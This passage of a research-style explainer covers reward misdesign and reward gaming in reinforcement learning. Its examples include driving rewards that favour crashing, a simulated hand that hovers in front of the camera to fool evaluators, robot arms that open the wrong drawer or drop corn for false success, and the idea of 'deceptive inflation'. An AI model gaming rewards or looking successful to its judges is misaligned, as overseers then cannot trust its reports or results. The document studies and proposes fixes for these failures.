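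Two of the five harmful cases are less convincing than the traffic cases because they depend on accepting the researchers' choice of true objective. In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counts as a failure because the true objective included the political damage from acting before the public could see a need. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Some doctors would prefer them, even though the true objective was to keep the patient's costs low.

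Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the reward and the true objective in most cases, so the gaming usually can't be blamed on a reward that had little to do with the objective. The exception was the motorway reward, where the correlation was negative in the policies they trained. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same traffic task. Speed and short commutes do go together under ordinary human driving, so checking the reward against normal traffic would not have revealed the problem.

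Sudden shifts are hard to catch by watching a trend, so Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors. Each detector compared a new policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had already checked. They measured how often the detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. On the motorway task with the speed reward, the three main detectors scored between 53% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

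### What crash rate would a driving reward accept?

Pan and colleagues deliberately made their rewards faulty, whereas Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined rewards that other researchers had used in earnest (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward in three simple cases: a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

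Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this hardly matters, but another came from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The CARLA reward gave 1 point for every metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that crashed 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip scored about 501, and a parked car scored 0.

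The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would tolerate. One was for crossing a road junction. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. The totals are as follows:

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
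- A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and earns −1.

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, and the failed one covers half of that, so the car travels roughly 110 metres per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 120 metres does better than one that stays parked.

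Under the strictest of the nine rewards, crashing about once per kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, which implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. For the junction reward to set the teenager's rate as the limit, its collision penalty would have to be around 180,000 instead of 10.

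One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The audit tested reward formulas, not cars. Under all nine rewards, a policy that could drive safely would score higher by arriving safely than by crashing. The danger is that a policy that can't yet drive safely may still score higher by setting off than by staying put. The audit's calculations also left out discounting, which nearly all the original projects used in training.

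Knox and colleagues did not see the trained cars exploit any blatant loopholes in their rewards. They suspect that the designers had already removed such loopholes by trial and error, adjusting the reward whenever a car did something strange. All eight teams that described their design process had worked this way. A reward adjusted like this may work in the situations the designers tried but fail in others.

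The same calculation works for a weapon, with holding fire in place of staying parked. If a designer gives 1 for hitting the right target, −10 for hitting a wrong one and 0 for holding fire, then firing earns more reward on average than holding fire whenever the policy is right more than ten times for each mistake, a success rate of about 91%. A designer who chose −10 because it looked severe might not realise that it still favours firing when nearly one shot in eleven hits a wrong target.

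### Rewards written by language models

Language models have since automated much of this trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 writes a reward function in code from a description of the task. The system uses that function to train a policy in simulation, then sends training statistics back to GPT-4, which revises the function. After several rounds, the system keeps the reward function that performed best. Eureka's reward functions outperformed human-written ones on a range of simulated robot tasks.

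Revision matters because first attempts can be poor, as some of the button-pressing rewards described earlier were. A reward that looks sensible can also favour failure. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a target 40 cm away, and the puck must stop within 5 cm of it. A language model might write a reward that subtracts the distance in metres between the puck and the target at each of 50 steps.

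One policy hits the puck hard, and the puck stops 6 cm short of the target after 10 steps, for a total reward of about −4.7. A gentler policy takes 25 steps and stops the puck 2 cm from the target, for a total of about −5.8. Training would favour the first policy because its total is higher, even though it fails the task. A bonus of 0.1 for every step the puck spends within 5 cm of the target would put the gentler policy ahead.

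The loop can find that repair if the statistics include the success rate, which would be zero for the hard hit. If a robot succeeds but moves violently, the statistics won't show the problem unless an engineer has also chosen to measure force or jerkiness. Published tests of these systems mostly report how often the robot completes its task and seldom measure how safely it moves, so there is little evidence on how often a generated reward leads to dangerous motion.

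## Simulated robots that gamed rewards learned from human judgment

Engineers can train a reward model on people's judgments instead of writing a reward formula, but policies have gamed these learned rewards too. In some experiments people misjudged what they saw, while in others every judgment was correct and the reward model still scored new behaviour wrongly.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

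In 2017 OpenAI used the preference method to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Evaluators approved of this behaviour, and the reward model learned to score it highly.

Lang and Forré (2025) write in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that evaluators sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of it. The two situations look much the same from one camera because a flat image has little depth information. Hovering in front of a ball is also easier than closing several fingers around it, so it was an easy way to earn approval.

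The reward model allowed for occasional random slips in either direction, but that allowance could not correct for these mistakes, which all favoured the same behaviour.

To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge. It gave no figures for how often evaluators had been fooled or how well the hand grasped afterwards, so the case is good evidence that this kind of gaming can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

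### When the judge sees only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the general problem. A person sees an observation, such as a video, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to that person.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A grasping hand and a hovering hand produce the same picture, and the judge thinks that picture is 80% likely to show a grasp, so the judge values it at 0.8. A policy that tries to grasp succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly drops the ball, which the judge values at 0. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while hovering always scores 0.8. Training therefore favours hovering, even though its true value is 0.

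A more suspicious judge would not help, because hovering would still look better than trying to grasp. If the judge thinks the picture is only 30% likely to show a grasp, hovering looks worth 0.3 and trying to grasp looks worth 0.18. The judge needs a picture in which hovering and grasping look different, which the white lines supplied.

Lang and colleagues split the judge's mistakes into overestimation and underestimation. If J is a policy's true value, E⁺ its average overestimation and E⁻ its average underestimation, then

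apparent value = J + E⁺ − E⁻

This is 0.6 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.48 for the policy that tries to grasp and 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for hovering.

If training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, but the truly best policy looks worse, then the trained policy has a lower J and a higher apparent value. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger than the best policy's, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

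Overjustification makes an AI's work somewhat worse. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because if it installed the software silently, it might look as if it had skipped the job. A robot might similarly waste time holding each finished part up to the camera.

Lang and Forré suggest crediting the feedback to what the judge believed. If someone praised the hovering hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, training should reward grasping. Engineers would need to know the judge's beliefs, and even that may not be enough. Let g be the value of grasping and h the value of hovering. In the example, the judge's choices reveal only that

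0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8

The correct values, g = 1 and h = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do g = 0 and h = 4, which would train the hand to hover. More comparisons of the same pictures produce the same equation. Lang and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs.

A second camera could resolve the ambiguity. Suppose it produces a picture that the judge thinks is 95% likely to show a grasp and 5% likely to show hovering. That adds the equation 0.95g + 0.05h = 0.95, and only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy both equations. The judge's beliefs have to vary enough across pictures to distinguish all the outcomes that matter.

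Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of their software examples, with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Real judges are harder to model because nobody knows their exact beliefs. A person judging a drone's behaviour from its own camera footage would similarly lack information if the footage did not show whether anyone was inside a building.

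### Correct judgments in the wrong places

The preference method can also fail when every judgment is correct. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it.

The resulting policies performed poorly, and one such experiment produced the endless rallies in Pong. Each run on the simulated robots used 700 comparisons, whether they were collected early or throughout training, so the difference in performance came from their timing.

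Updating the reward model helps the policy that trains alongside it, but the finished reward model may still work poorly for training another policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) took reward models that had received comparisons throughout training, froze them, and used each one to train new policies from scratch for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

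The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new ones. With the longest training, most of the clips showed good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned too little about clumsy movement, which is how every new policy moves at first.

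An engineer who reuses a reward model for a new robot or a larger network could run into this problem even if the first policy worked well. However, the experiment covered only one simple robot, and the researchers did not find the same effect of longer training in a small grid world.

### Features that merely accompany success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave reward models far more data in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They simulated a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, an assistive robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and another scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward compared every pair of runs in a collection. The largest collection had 324 runs, or 52,326 pairs.

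The reward models were accurate on comparisons from runs left out of their training data, but most of the policies trained on them were bad. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded when trained on the true reward instead.

| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
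| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues showed that the problem was the learned reward, not a failure of RL to find behaviour that scored well under it. They used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task with the most data, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277, while the much better policy trained on the true reward averaged 124.

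In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards, towards the patient's head, usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It correctly scored a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth lower than one at the mouth, but it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than either. The recorded runs contained too few examples of a spoon behind the head to correct this error.

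The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recorded runs, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the reward model included a small bonus for speed. The arm could spin much faster than in any recorded run and collect enough of this bonus to outweigh its failure to reach the target. Its performance improved a lot when the researchers removed speed and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model.

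Removing a relevant input from a reward model can make a robot fail badly. In another version of the feeding task, the comparisons depended on what happened to the food, but the reward model received no information about it. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't see the food either. Unlike the people who watched the simulated hand, the judge here had all the relevant information, and only the reward model lacked it.

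### A nut that never reached the peg

Reward models built on vision-language models can also make such crude errors, despite starting with broad knowledge of images. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026) used one, Qwen3-VL, to train a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the model predicted from video frames whether the arm had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

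The cause was false positives. When the researchers tested the model on clips from three demonstrations, it classified 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successes, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. An unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

Gumbsch and colleagues repaired the reward by rewriting the instruction, without retraining the model. They cut each demonstration into clips of increasing length, labelled each clip as finished or unfinished, and gave a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates and examples of its mistakes. The second model proposed a new instruction, which the program kept if it improved this score:

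share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

An instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores 1.01. Wrongly accepting one more of every 100 unfinished clips lowers the score as much as missing every success. The researchers repeated the 100-step search ten times and kept the best result to avoid getting an instruction that rejects everything.

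There is some evidence for this weighting. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a study of agents that follow instructions in games, compared a reward model that missed some successes with one that rewarded some failures, and found that the missed successes did less damage. Missing a success slows learning, whereas rewarding a failure teaches the agent the wrong behaviour.

Under the new instruction for the nut task, the model had to check that the nut was fully seated on the peg, with no visible gap. False positives on the demonstration clips fell from 5.3% to zero, and the share of finished clips recognised rose from 0.6% to 14.9%. In a task where the robot picked up and placed a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of finished clips recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same demonstrations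 that the researchers used to choose the instruction.

Training with the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% across four tabletop tasks, including the nut task. When the arm had to push a mug under a coffee machine, it did nearly as well as when trained with the true reward. In these tests, the model gave a reward only at the end of each attempt, which takes less computation than judging every step. The method also worked in a small trial with a physical arm.

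Some of the instructions were odd. One described a blue stick as red, and the one for the mug required a small green dot near the machine's spout. They suited how the model interpreted those images, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could fit a few demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

*VLAW* (2026) describes a simpler way to reduce false positives, which is to count an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts that people had labelled.

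### Would more or better feedback help?

With more comparisons, success in the feeding task rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. Scratching barely improved, even though the robot could learn the task from the true reward. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, and the reward model did not learn that combination from the raw measurements. When Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch, performance rose sharply.

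More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies either. When the researchers added noise to the judgments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Better labels help. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm on comparisons made by the vision-language model Gemini. The arm succeeded 70% of the time across four tasks, compared with 78% when the comparisons were error-free. The gap might be larger in ordinary RLHF, because this method learns directly from a fixed set of recorded runs, without a reward model, which gave the policy less opportunity to search for scoring errors.

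The choice of behaviours to compare also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and trains a policy on it. That policy's runs are then compared with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use, to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. If cars have learned to block a slip road, for example, the comparisons show that behaviour next to more ordinary driving. On the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues had designed, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

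The comparisons in those experiments came from a simulated judge with access to the true objective. A person comparing the hovering hand with a real grasp from the same camera angle could not tell which was better, so their choice would provide no useful information for the correction.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons from the newest policy over 50 rounds, as Christiano and colleagues had done with their own policies. The reward model stayed accurate on test comparisons, but the policy still did badly. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that regular updates don't guarantee a good policy.

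A KL penalty did not help either. Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour, using a separate neural network to estimate how far it had moved. The policy exploited errors in that estimate as well, and its performance got worse.

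## Physical robots trained on learned rewards

A robot can learn to game a reward model in simulation and then repeat the behaviour on physical hardware. *CRITICHACK* (October 2026) showed this with a real arm, which training made almost three times as likely to open the wrong drawer. There is less evidence about robots that learn on the hardware itself, but by the end of its training, one such arm often dropped corn outside a pot instead of into it.

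### Opening the wrong drawer

A simulated arm in front of a three-drawer cabinet is told to "open the middle drawer". It succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a run counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further and does not complete the task. All other failures form a third group. The researchers sorted the runs using the simulator's drawer positions, which the reward models never received.

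Training began with a policy that had learned only by copying demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of this policy with RL, giving each copy 5,040 practice runs and changing only the reward. Two of the rewards came from the general robot reward models Robometer and RoboReward. Robometer received eight frames of video with the instruction, and its estimated probability of success served as the reward. The researchers converted RoboReward's grades to a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they trained other copies on true completion, measured as the distance the middle drawer opened divided by 54 mm.

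| Reward used in training | Change in success rate | Change in wrong-drawer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The margins of error are roughly 3 to 5 points, so the small rise in wrong-drawer failures under the control could be chance. All five training runs with Robometer increased these failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while the five control runs changed them by −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. The starting policy, the scene and the training algorithm were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the reward.

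The success rates overstate Robometer's performance. Success rose by 10 points across its eight training runs, but about half of that increase came from runs in which the arm also opened the upper drawer. When success is measured by true completion, about three-quarters of the increase came from runs in which the arm did not open the upper drawer.

Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy and compared its results under the same test conditions before and after training. Across five training runs with Robometer, 302 tests that had failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly replaced ineffective movements with effective ones, but the arm made some of those on the wrong drawer.

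### The same policies on a real arm

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 robot arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained on true completion, with 120 trials per condition. They mixed the order of the trials so that gradual changes in the equipment would not favour any condition.

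The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The Robometer policies did so in 24.2%, and the true-completion policies in 10.0%. Each Robometer policy did it 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, and no true-completion policy did it more than 5 times. The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups of policies runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

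The Robometer policies opened the correct drawer in 17.5% of trials, less often than they opened the wrong one. The success rate was 10.8% before training, but 120 trials are too few to be sure that it rose. The evidence that success and wrong-drawer failures rise together therefore comes mainly from the simulation.

In the hardware trials, the researchers tested one task on one arm and did not include policies trained with RoboReward. All the learning took place in simulation. But unlike riding a box in hide-and-seek, pulling the wrong drawer doesn't depend on faulty physics, so there was no reason for the behaviour to disappear on a real robot.

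### Why two standard checks missed it

Before training, engineers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures. During training, they check that the success rate is rising. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every success outscores every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

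The overall figure is an average across the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The starting policy failed in 424 of 512 runs. In 72 of these it opened the wrong drawer, and in the other 352 it failed in some other way. Robometer separated successes from those 352 very well, with an AUROC of 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

By the same arithmetic, a reward model that always scored the wrong drawer above the right one could still reach 0.76 overall, because this failure, the most important one, was too rare in the test data to affect the result much.

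The success rate rose because most of the starting policy's failures received low scores. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all runs. Opening either drawer scored above the overall average, so training made both outcomes more common, as with the red and blue crates in the earlier KL-penalty example.

Harder optimisation against a learned reward can lower the success rate, which an engineer would notice. In a simpler experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and let training choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which the policy turns into movements. In one run that used Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. When the same training rewarded actual task completion instead, it produced 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure.

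In these simpler experiments, acting on the wrong object became clearly more common with training in 11 of 29 combinations of task, reward model and training run. This happened in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, a reward model that compares the final image with the instruction. These proportions depend on which tasks and models the researchers chose, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

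Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened but had trouble matching it to the drawer named in the instruction. The researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer, now the correct one, averaged 0.60. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer slightly higher when the instruction named the top one.

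### Predicting the failure before training

If an outcome becomes more common whenever it scores above the runs it competes with, engineers can check for reward gaming before training. They collect one batch of runs from the starting policy, sort them by outcome, score them with the reward model and compare the averages. On the drawer task, runs involving the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs, a sign that training may make that error more common. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. If there is no simulator, a person can sort the runs by watching videos.

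Luo and colleagues tested the idea on a second task, in which a simulated arm must put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy was trained to imitate demonstrations, half of which stacked the red cube and half the decoy. It chose a cube mostly by position, and colour had little effect.

Robometer's scores also depended on the cube's position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, stacking the correct cube scored 0.55 on average from the first position and 0.73 from the second, while stacking the decoy scored 0.52 and 0.67. The wrong stack therefore scored higher when the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy was in the second. The researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common in this layout but not in two others.

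All three predictions were correct. In the flagged layout, Robometer training raised wrong stacks from 20% of runs to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, Robometer training eliminated wrong stacks too, so its effect depended on where the cubes stood. It also eliminated them in the third layout, where the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Success reached 88% and 84% in these last two layouts.

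The third layout also showed that the rule can fail when applied to each decoy colour separately. Used that way, it wrongly predicted that training would favour the near-red decoy over the correct cube. A version that assumed the policy makes one choice of position for both colours predicted the result correctly. Robometer gave the blue decoy very low scores, so on balance the correct cube's position earned more. To use the rule, engineers have to know which behaviours the policy can trade against each other, and this may be hard to work out for a more complicated robot.

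The check gave the right answer in all nine of the full training experiments, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It would also have worked on real video. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the physical arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. But the check can only flag kinds of failure that someone has labeled, so an engineer who sorted the drawer runs into just successes and failures would have had no warning.

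### Putting the scene back

Weaker optimisation does not solve the problem. From the first checkpoint onwards, the longer the policy trained with Robometer, the further it moved from its starting behaviour and the more often it opened the wrong drawer. Stopping early would have reduced these errors, but also the gain in success.

Luo and colleagues instead changed what the reward model receives. After each simulated run, they restored the simulator to its state at each of the eight video frames, returned every object the instruction did not name to its original position, and rendered new frames for Robometer to score. The frames from a run that opened only the upper drawer now showed an arm beside an unchanged cabinet, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. This was below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase.

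Training with the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. Training on true completion produced almost the same results. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, training with the re-rendered frames eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

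The researchers tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successful runs. Because nearly all its successes went unrewarded, training reduced them from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it does not work for a robot that learns on real hardware. It also hides side effects. If an arm knocked over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the program would stand the vase up again before scoring the run. The method stops a robot from earning reward by moving the wrong object but does not penalise the robot for moving it.

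### Learning on the robot itself

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced the reward model that *CRITICHACK* later tested. They trained it on more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. They then used it to train a physical Franka arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table and put it on the table. The arm started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers left π0 unchanged and used RL to train a smaller policy to choose the noise, normally random, that π0 turns into movements.

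The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and ended it, so people only had to reset the scene. The arm lost one point at each step until success, but got back between 0 and 1 point for progress. When the model wrongly detected success, training therefore treated the task as finished, and the arm avoided the penalties for the remaining steps.

After about 40 minutes of practice, the arm trained with Robometer succeeded 85% of the time and the arm trained with RoboReward 55%, each over 20 trials. The researchers also checked the successes that the two models had reported during training:

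| Reward model | Real successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm had picked up something other than the bowl. Nearly nine in ten of its reported successes were false, yet the arm's actual success rate rose from 20% to 55%. As in the drawer experiments, an engineer watching only the success rate might have concluded that the reward was sound.

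In a harder task, the arm had to put corn into a pot that stood in the dish rack, then put the lid on the pot. π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the maximum score, which moved the arm on to the second stage. After training with RoboReward, the arm often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

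The arm scored higher by dropping the corn in the wrong place than by continuing to try, as long as RoboReward counted the drop as a success. The arm lost 2 points per step in the first stage and 1 point per step in the second, again with a progress score added back. Without the progress score or discounting, an arm that never completes the first stage loses 400 points over the 200 steps allowed. If it drops the corn beside the pot at step 60 and RoboReward counts this as a success, it loses 120 points in the first stage and at most 200 in the second, or at most 320 in total.

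This looks like reward gaming that arose during training on a physical robot, since the arm earned more reward by failing. However, the evidence is weaker than in the drawer experiments. π0 made this mistake before training, so the false successes may have preserved it without making it more common. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with an arm trained on the true outcome.

### Two results for the same reward model

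Robometer reported no false successes in the bowl trial but rewarded the wrong drawer in *CRITICHACK*, probably because the wrong object there was harder to tell from the right one. A bowl looks different from the other things on a table, whereas two drawers in a cabinet may differ only in their position. The stacking scores support this explanation, since Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy an average of 0.12 to 0.17 but stacks of the near-red decoy 0.52 to 0.67.

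Robometer's training may have left this gap. To teach it to give no credit for the wrong task, Liang and colleagues paired videos with instructions from other tasks. On new pairs of videos showing different tasks, it chose the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But in many such pairs the videos are easy to tell apart, as when one shows stirring a pot and the other unzipping a pencil case. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

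A difference in settings does not explain the conflict. In the bowl trial, an attempt counted as a success when Robometer's probability exceeded 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied the same threshold to 4,464 simulated drawer runs, and it accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes. It also accepted the failures after fewer steps, 236 on average compared with 295. When Luo and colleagues trained policies with the full scoring scheme from the Robometer paper, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points.

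The bowl trial was also small. Even if 15% of Robometer's reported successes were false on average, 18 in a row would all be correct about one time in twenty. Its clean record is good evidence that it was much better than RoboReward at that task, but provides little evidence about rare errors or other tasks.

### Guarding a success detector

Robots that learn on hardware often use a success detector trained for a single task, so engineers can train it on likely mistakes in advance. For each of their assembly tasks, Johannsmeier and Narang collected about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. They deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module that was only partly inserted or was touching the wrong slot. They then froze the detector. Averaged over five training runs, the resulting policies inserted the memory module in 98% of attempts.

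Their reward threshold of 0.85 removes false successes that the detector scores below that level, but not those that score as high as real successes, as the wrong drawer did.

A frozen detector can't learn to reject a trick that appears only during training. Retraining the detector after each round, as the *SERL* software does, can correct this. This method, known as VICE, labels the policy's real successes as failures along with its tricks, so the detector needs enough genuine images of success to outweigh the wrong labels.

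Johannsmeier and Narang also had an operator watch the arm and take over whenever it behaved unsafely or lost its alignment. The computer stored each correction as a demonstration, giving the policy better behaviour to imitate. An attentive operator may also notice early that the arm is gaming the reward. But the detector still supplies the reward, so taking over does not cancel any reward the arm has already received for a false success.

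### Practising in a learned world model

Some engineers avoid wear on the robot by training its policy inside a world model, which generates video of what would happen after each action. A reward model then scores the video. The policy can earn false rewards if the video shows incorrect physics or if the reward model scores the video incorrectly.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) found that existing world models made policies look better than they were. For example, the generated video might show an object jumping into the gripper before any contact, depicting a grasp that never happened. One cause is that demonstrations mostly show success, so a world model trained on them has few examples of what follows a mistake.

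The errors were largest for weak policies and unfamiliar situations. In one test, the researchers moved a bowl outside the area covered by the training data, and a fixed policy's success rate in an ordinary physics simulator fell from 68% to zero. Their uncorrected world model estimated a fall from 60% to only 36%.

To correct the world model, the researchers recorded a policy's runs, including its failures. They gave the world model the first image, the instruction and the actions from each recording and had it generate the rest of the video. They trained a second network to distinguish the generated videos from the recorded ones, and trained the world model to reduce the differences that the second network found. The second network compared several seconds of video at a time, because a missed grasp may become obvious only when the arm lifts and the object stays behind. After this training,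 the estimates in the bowl test were 64% and 4%.

Liu and colleagues recorded 80 runs on a physical two-armed robot for each of four tasks: setting a bottle upright, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. They used the recordings to correct the world model and to train and test the success detector. They then ran 600 trials on the robot. The starting policy succeeded in 31% of its trials, a policy trained in the uncorrected world model in 39%, and a policy trained in the corrected one in 51%. Training in the uncorrected model still improved on the starting policy, so the model's errors had not made the training useless.

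These trials compared finished policies. The researchers separately measured how many of the rewards earned in the world model were false by replaying actions from training in a physics simulator. In the last round they tested, agreement between the rewards and the simulator's results scored 86% for the corrected world model and 80% for the uncorrected one, averaged over successes and failures. Some false rewards remained, and the simulator only approximates a real robot. The world model stays fixed while the policy trains, so a policy that changes a lot may reach situations in which nobody has compared the generated video with a real run.

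## Simulated air combat and the tactics its scoring produced

Air combat programs learn mostly in simulators, because nobody can fly the thousands of real dogfights needed to train a policy. In the simulator, a scoring rule defines a win. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the best-known contest between such programs, the winner flew straight at its opponents and sometimes passed within 100 feet of them. The scoring did not discourage such passes, which real pilots avoid.

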